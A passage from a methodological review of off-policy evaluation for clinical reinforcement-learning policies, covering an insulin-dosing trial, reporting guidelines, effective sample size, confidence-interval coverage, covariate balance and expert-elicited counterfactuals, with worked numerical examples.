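The only way to check a policy's estimated value is to treat patients under that policy. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports a retrospective evaluation followed by a small trial of a system that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients. The researchers trained the system on records from 12,981 patients, partly to improve predicted blood glucose and partly to imitate doctors' doses, which kept its advice close to ordinary practice.

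In the retrospective evaluation, the system had a higher WIS estimate than the alternatives. Patients also had better glucose control when their actual dose was close to the recommended one, although such comparisons are open to the confounding described above. The researchers then asked an expert panel to judge doses for 40 patients. The system's doses differed from the panel's by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for those with intermediate experience and 0.95 for senior doctors.

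Sixteen patients took part in the trial for five days each. Doctors could reject the system's advice but adopted 90.2% of it. The main outcome was the change in average daily blood glucose, which fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L between the first and last 24 hours. The share of time in the target range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%, the share of time with low glucose stayed at just over 1%, and no patient had severe hypoglycaemia.

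That is encouraging evidence of feasibility and short-term safety. But the trial had no control group, and the patients were in hospital to improve their glucose control, so many would probably have improved under ordinary care. Wang and colleagues did not compare the WIS estimate with the trial's results. They would have needed to predict average glucose under the policy for similar patients and check the prediction against the glucose measured in the trial.

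Data from earlier randomised trials can provide a partial check. *Personalizing renal replacement therapy initiation in the intensive care unit* (2024) used the AKIKI trials to validate a learned strategy for starting kidney replacement therapy. Random assignment removes confounding from the comparison between a trial's strategies. But the patients followed those strategies, not the learned one, so its value still has to be estimated indirectly.

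None of the studies in this section compared an off-policy estimate with the outcomes of patients treated under the same policy. Restricted policies would make such a comparison more practical. A randomised trial would need about 35,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the overall fall in mortality estimated for the diuretic policy, from 6.2% to 5.7%. About 1,800 in each group would be enough to detect the estimated fall from 3.8% to 2.2% among patients in the divergent states.

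## Diagnostics and reporting guidelines

Few learned policies are tested in trials, so readers usually have to judge a policy from what its developers report. Since 2018, researchers have published several sets of guidelines for these reports. The guidelines identify the same main dangers but differ in how much evidence they require.

### What researchers are asked to report

After their 2018 test on sepsis patients, Gottesman and colleagues recommended that other researchers ask clinicians whether the record contains everything that guides treatment, and evaluate only policies close to current practice. They also recommended examining the importance weights and making sure that the effective sample size (ESS) is large enough.

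Experts should review the states, the reward and the learned policy, because some mistakes don't show up in an off-policy estimate. In one study, the researchers' algorithm could choose only whether to intubate a patient, and it recommended intubation noticeably more often than clinicians did. It had learned to identify patients who needed more care, and intubation was the only treatment it could recommend. When the researchers also let it choose fluids and vasopressors, the excess disappeared.

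Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) then published a shorter guide for readers of such studies, *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, in *Nature Medicine*. They posed three questions: whether the algorithm had all the variables that influence clinicians' decisions, how many patients the estimate really rests on, and whether the policy will behave as intended in practice. On the last question, they warned that a policy may fail at another hospital, or at the same one a year later if standards of treatment change.

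Rhee's stroke study turned its own difficulties into a six-step checklist:

1. Report a fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) estimate. If the learning algorithm's own estimate is at least twice as large, do not interpret that estimate alone.
2. Check that the ESS is at least 10% of the number of patients. Rhee also compared the doubly robust estimate with FQE and counted a difference below 0.02 as agreement.
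3. Calculate an E-value. Rhee rated 18.37 as a pass and 4.70 as marginal, though both came from the unusual formula described earlier.
4. Remove prognosis from the reward and repeat the evaluation.
5. Compare the result with analyses that do not use reinforcement learning.
6. Check whether the findings hold across subgroups, and treat subgroup results as ideas for trials.

Rhee presents the checklist as a practical version of "seven evaluation pitfalls" in the 2019 guidelines, but those guidelines contain only the three questions above. The checklist comes from one registry, and Rhee says it still needs testing elsewhere.

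Zhao's "evidence ladder" covers a policy's whole development, starting with whether the decision problem makes clinical sense and whether the records can support a comparison. Estimation and stress testing come next, followed by prospective studies and monitoring after deployment. Zhao also proposes an "evidence card" on which researchers would state the highest stage they had reached, their assumptions, and the policies they had rejected.

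| | Gottesman and colleagues, 2018 | Gottesman and colleagues, 2019 | Rhee, 2026 | Zhao, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Evaluate only treatments with enough data | Prefer refinements of current practice | Judge support by the ESS | Check clinically important states; report the share of decisions outside reliable support |
| Weights | Examine their distribution and the ESS | Ask how large the ESS is | ESS of at least 10% | Report the ESS and the policy's distance from practice |
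| Estimators | None required; avoid plots of mortality against dose difference | None required | FQE, checked against a doubly robust estimate | At least two kinds where feasible, with confidence intervals |
| Confounding | Ask clinicians what the record leaves out | Ask whether the algorithm had every relevant variable | E-value, reward without prognosis, other causal analyses | State causal assumptions and missing variables; test sensitivity |
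| Prospective testing | No trial specified; expert review | Ask whether the policy will work as intended | Treat subgroup findings as ideas for trials | Silent use, limited use, then controlled studies |

Rhee's checklist is the easiest to apply because it gives numbers, but some of them have little justification. Zhao asks for the most information but sets no pass mark, so readers must decide for themselves whether an evaluation is adequate.

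The best-known formal standards for clinical AI address kinds of study other than off-policy evaluation. TRIPOD+AI is for models that predict a diagnosis or outcome, DECIDE-AI is for the first uses of a system at the bedside, and CONSORT-AI is for randomised trials. A study could follow every applicable part of these standards without reporting an effective sample size or a behaviour model. Zhao's card would cover both, but it is one researcher's proposal.

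### How often studies follow the rules

Only partial counts are available. Rhee applied the checklist to three widely cited papers: the AI Clinician, a 2024 sepsis study and a 2025 study of coronary artery disease. None reported FQE (step 1) or steps 4 to 6. Faulting the AI Clinician for omitting FQE is a little unfair, because it appeared a year before the paper that introduced the method. Rhee's own study failed the ESS test in step 2.

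The larger review by Smit and colleagues checked whether studies mentioned the three causal assumptions, and few mentioned all three. Neither count gives the share of studies that report the effective sample size or the distribution of the weights, which researchers have been advised to examine since 2018.

### Looking at the weights

A plot of the rescaled weights shows whether a few patients determine the estimate. In a study of ventilator settings by Volkers and colleagues, which used 7,281 patients from MIMIC-IV, one learned policy had a high estimated value under weighted importance sampling (WIS), and its bootstrap distribution looked good. But two of the 1,457 test patients had 46% and 25% of the total weight. When the researchers removed those two, the estimate became more variable and its lower bound fell.

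The bootstrap had not revealed this because a bootstrap sample leaves out both of the influential patients only about one time in seven.

A plot of the weights can't show whether they are correct. A behaviour model that leaves out how sick patients are may give them all similar weights, which looks ideal on a plot. The average weight before rescaling is a partial check because it should be close to 1. An average of 200 billion or more, which the stroke study's figures imply, suggests that the estimated probabilities are badly wrong.

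### What the effective sample size leaves out

The ESS reduces the distribution of weights to one number. In the ventilator example it must have been below 4, which is a clear warning. But a high ESS is much less informative than a low one.

Dutta, Liu and Tang (2026) argue in *Clarifying Uncertainty Quantification in Off-Policy Evaluation* that researchers read too much into the effective sample size (ESS). They describe the ESS as an approximation designed for weighted importance sampling (WIS), and point out that even for WIS it ignores how much outcomes vary.

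Suppose two hospitals each have 100 patients with a non-zero weight, 50 with a weight of 1 and 50 with a weight of 3. The ESS at each hospital is then 200² ÷ 500 = 80. Survival counts as +100 and death as −100, and outcomes are unrelated to the weights. The standard error is then the standard deviation of the outcomes divided by √80.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Survival under the policy | 80% | 98% |
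| Standard deviation of outcomes | 80 | 28 |
| ESS | 80 | 80 |
| Standard error of the estimate | 8.9 | 3.1 |
| 95% margin of error | ±17.5 | ±6.1 |

The error at Hospital A is nearly three times the error at Hospital B, although the weights are identical. Even Hospital B's error may be too large for the estimate to be useful. If 98% of its patients already survive under their clinicians' care, preventing every death would add only 4 points, which is less than the margin of error.

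The ESS can also be high when the records contain no evidence about the policy's main treatment. For example, a policy might give a new drug to 90% of patients, chosen at random, and leave the other 10% to their clinicians. Suppose none of the 1,000 patients in the records received the drug. With one decision per patient, each recorded treatment is a tenth as likely under the policy as under the clinicians, so every patient has a weight of 0.1. Because the weights are equal, the ESS is 1,000. WIS then returns the average outcome under the clinicians' care, as if the drug had no effect. In this case the average weight reveals the problem, because it is 0.1 instead of 1.

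Volkers and colleagues found that the ESS can mislead in practice too. They added it to the learning algorithm's objective to favour policies they could evaluate. The resulting policies had a large ESS but were no closer to what clinicians did. A constraint that directly penalised differences from clinicians' treatment probabilities generalised better to new patients. Neither approach produced policies that consistently outperformed clinicians.

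The ESS has no direct meaning for FQE, because FQE doesn't use importance weights. FQE fits its regression to every recorded step, including steps from patients whose treatment later departed from the policy. A linear model and a neural network fitted to the same records can give very different values for a policy, while the ESS stays the same. In the November 2026 sepsis study, FQE undervalued the clinicians' policy by about 0.07, even though that policy had the maximum ESS of 500.

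Doubly robust estimates fall in between, since a better regression can make them more precise without changing the ESS.

A low ESS is still a reason to be careful with FQE. It often means that the policy chooses treatments clinicians seldom gave, and FQE then has to extrapolate. But it doesn't indicate the size or direction of the resulting error.

### Where the 10% threshold comes from

Rhee calls an ESS of 10% "a commonly recommended practical threshold" and credits it to Kang and Schafer (2008), *Demystifying Double Robustness*. That article is about estimating an average when some people's outcomes are missing. Its stated purposes are to explain doubly robust methods and to test them when both of their models are moderately wrong, not to set a minimum ESS. Its conclusion that weighted estimates are sensitive to errors in small probabilities supports the general concern about extreme weights,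 but not the 10% figure.

A percentage is also an odd way to set a minimum for precision, because precision depends on the number of patients. The table uses the outcomes from Hospital A, which have a standard deviation of 80 points.

| Patients | ESS | Share | Standard error | 10% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 10% | 11.3 | Pass |
| 44,894 | 1,122 | 2.5% | 2.4 | Fail |
| 44,894 | 4,489 | 10% | 1.2 | Pass |

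The middle row shows the share that Rhee reports for the policy learned after removing prognosis from the reward. This row fails the rule, although its standard error would be about a fifth of the first row's.

The ESS percentage has some use as a measure of how far a policy departs from current practice. The estimate for a policy with an ESS of 2.5% relies heavily on patients who received unusual treatment, for whom the behaviour model is likely to be least accurate. Researchers could report the percentage for that purpose, and judge precision by comparing the standard error with the gain they hope to detect.

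### When estimators agree

Comparing estimators can reveal errors that affect only one of them. For example, a single patient with an enormous weight can distort WIS, and a regression that extrapolates badly can distort FQE. If the two estimates disagree, at least one is wrong. Zhao asks researchers to report the disagreement as a finding instead of choosing the more favourable number.

Agreement is weaker evidence because, as in several of the earlier cases, estimators can share hidden confounding, timing errors or even the same regression.

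Kang and Schafer's simulation shows that two models can look reasonable and still fail together. They gave an imaginary analyst distorted versions of the variables that determined both the outcomes and whose outcomes were recorded. In one sample, the analyst's outcome regression explained 81% of the variation, and both models' predictions correlated at about 0.9 with those of the correct models. Yet none of the doubly robust methods improved on simple regression. Kang and Schafer concluded that "two wrong models are not better than one", at least in some settings.

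Estimators should count as agreeing only if their estimates differ by much less than the claimed gain. Rhee's tolerance of 0.02 was too large by this standard. Agreement is also stronger evidence if each estimator has first recovered the known value of the clinicians' own policy.

### Narrow intervals around wrong values

Dutta and colleagues suggest comparing estimators by their confidence intervals. Every method's interval is in the same units as the policy's value, so readers can compare its width with the claimed benefit. In simulations, where researchers know the true value, they can also measure *coverage*, the share of intervals that contain that value. Coverage should be 95% for 95% intervals.

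Hospital researchers can report the width of a confidence interval but can't measure its coverage, because they don't know the policy's true value. This matters when they use the interval to decide whether a policy is safe. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* describes a narrow interval centred above the current policy's value as a sign that deployment is safe. That would be reasonable if the estimate were unbiased, but a biased estimate can also have a narrow interval.

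Suppose confounding makes an estimate 5 points too high on a scale from −100 to +100, which equals 2.5 percentage points of survival. Outcomes again have a standard deviation of 80 points. The table shows what happens to a nominal 95% interval as the data grow.

| ESS | 95% margin of error | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±15.7 | 90% |
| 400 | ±7.8 | 76% |
| 1,600 | ±3.9 | 29% |
| 6,400 | ±2.0 | 0.1% |

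Adding patients reduces the random error but not the bias, so the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value. Kang and Schafer's rule of thumb is that intervals begin to deteriorate when the bias exceeds about 40% of the estimate's standard deviation. At that point, a nominal 95% interval still covers the true value about 93% of the time. With an effective sample size of 6,400, the bias in this example is five times the standard deviation.

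*Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits* (2026) found that, in problems with a single decision, the coverage of bootstrap intervals depended strongly on the accuracy of the estimates. The paper attributes this dependence to bias in the intervals.

An interval can also be too narrow because it omits a source of random error, as the FQE intervals did in the November 2026 sepsis study. Refitting the regression on each bootstrap sample would have included that error. In simulations of several bootstrap methods, *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found much wider intervals when the data came from a policy other than the one being evaluated, particularly in small samples. A very narrow interval is therefore suspect when the policy differs greatly from current practice.

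Intervals are still more useful than the ESS for comparing methods if readers treat them as a lower limit on the uncertainty. Hidden confounding requires the separate bounds described in the stroke section, and treatments that clinicians rarely gave require a range like the one for ICU-Sepsis.

### Covariate balance after weighting

Covariate balance, a standard check in causal inference, tests the weights more directly. If the behaviour probabilities are right, the patients who received a treatment should resemble the whole cohort after weighting.

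The earlier example of 1,000 patients, half of them severely ill, shows what this check can detect. Clinicians left 420 patients untreated, only 20 of whom were severely ill. The table gives the share of severe cases among the untreated after weighting, which should be 50%.

| Estimated chance of no treatment, mild / severe | ESS | Severe cases after weighting | Estimated survival if no one is treated |
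|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 / 0.04 (correct) | 76 | 50% | 67.5% |
| 0.70 / 0.14 | 278 | 20% | 84.0% |
| 0.42 / 0.42 | 420 | 5% | 92.4% |

The two wrong models have a higher ESS, but the balance check detects both. If severity is missing from the record, the check can't detect them because there are no severity values to compare.

In *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026) applied the check to the usual sepsis problem, with 25 dose combinations and up to 18 four-hour steps. They estimated clinicians' choices with a model that combines many decision trees, then compared patients who received different sequences of treatment. In the test patients, weighting brought the groups closer together for only the first two steps. For fluids alone, with five dose levels, the improvement lasted four steps.

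These limits are consistent with a shortage of patients. Two steps with 25 treatments give 25² = 625 possible sequences, as do four steps with five treatments. A third step with 25 treatments gives 15,625, nearly one for each patient in the usual MIMIC-III cohorts. Sample size clearly mattered. In the larger training set, balance with 25 treatments improved for three steps, but when Spear and colleagues cut that set to the size of the test set, the improvement lasted only as long as it had in the test patients.

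A more basic problem with the method is that, after the first step, patients' measurements partly reflect the treatment they have already received. If a trial assigned vasopressors at random at 08:00, the treated group should have higher blood pressure at noon. The check would count that difference as imbalance, even though there was no confounding. A fairer check would test whether patients with the same earlier treatment were alike before they received different doses. The sepsis result therefore can't separate confounding or a poor behaviour model from real effects of treatment.

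The study's numerical threshold is also hard to interpret. A common rule is to accept differences between groups of less than 0.25 standard deviations. Spear and colleagues divided by the standard error instead, which is much smaller in a large sample, and acknowledged that the usual threshold might not apply. On their scale, the difference between two groups with no underlying difference would exceed 0.25 by chance about 80% of the time.

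The more useful finding is that balance seemed to improve throughout the stay with either capped or rescaled weights. But over a long stay, nearly every patient's weight reaches the cap, so patients count almost equally and the weighted comparison is almost the same as the unweighted one. Rescaling has a similar effect when only one patient received a given treatment sequence, because that patient's weight becomes 1 whatever the behaviour model predicted. Researchers who use such weights for their estimate should therefore check balance with the original weights too.

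Covariate balance can't detect confounding by a factor missing from the record, although Spear and colleagues also describe it as a test for hidden confounding. A model that correctly predicts treatment from the recorded measurements will balance those measurements, even if clinicians also responded to something nobody wrote down.

### Asking clinicians about treatments not given

The diagnostics above can reveal some weaknesses in an estimate, but they don't add evidence about treatments that patients never received. In 2023, Tang and Wiens proposed adding such evidence by asking clinicians what would probably have happened under another treatment.

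The first example in this reference shows the possible benefit. Clinicians treated 10 of 100 patients, 8 of those 10 survived, and the policy would treat everyone. Suppose that experts review the other 90 and judge that 80% would have survived with treatment. Using their judgments as if they were outcomes gives:

(8 + 90 × 0.8) ÷ 100 = 0.80

This estimate is the same as the importance sampling estimate but much steadier. One more death among the treated patients would lower it by one percentage point, compared with ten for the importance sampling estimate.

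However, the experts' errors carry over almost directly into the estimate. If they are too optimistic and say 90%, the estimate rises to 0.89. Reviewing more patients doesn't help if the experts make the same mistake about all of them.

Experts may also know something the record leaves out. In the version of this example with hidden confounding, only half of the other 90 patients would have survived with treatment. Doctors who had seen them might judge this correctly, which would give the true value of 0.53 instead of 0.8. Experts who read only the charts years later would probably lack this knowledge.

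Sequences of decisions make the task much harder. An expert has to judge what would happen if the policy also made every later decision, which is hard to imagine for a policy nobody has used. The number of judgments can also be large. The 3,855 test patients in the 2018 experiment had about 50,000 steps in total, so if the policy disagreed with clinicians at 30% of them, the experts would have to make about 15,000 judgments.

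One safeguard is to use the experts' judgments as the predictions in a doubly robust estimator. If the experts say 90% for all 100 patients, the outcomes of the ten treated patients bring the estimate back to 0.80. But the estimate again depends on those ten, and one more death would change it by ten percentage points. Researchers face a similar choice when they add synthetic patients from a generative model. *PERRY* notes that such data can make estimates more accurate but may be biased, and proposes two ways to calculate confidence intervals that remain valid.

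Researchers can also measure the experts' accuracy by asking them to predict the outcomes of patients who did receive the treatment, without showing them what happened. With ten such patients, the observed survival rate has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so this test could easily miss a 10-point error in the experts' predictions.
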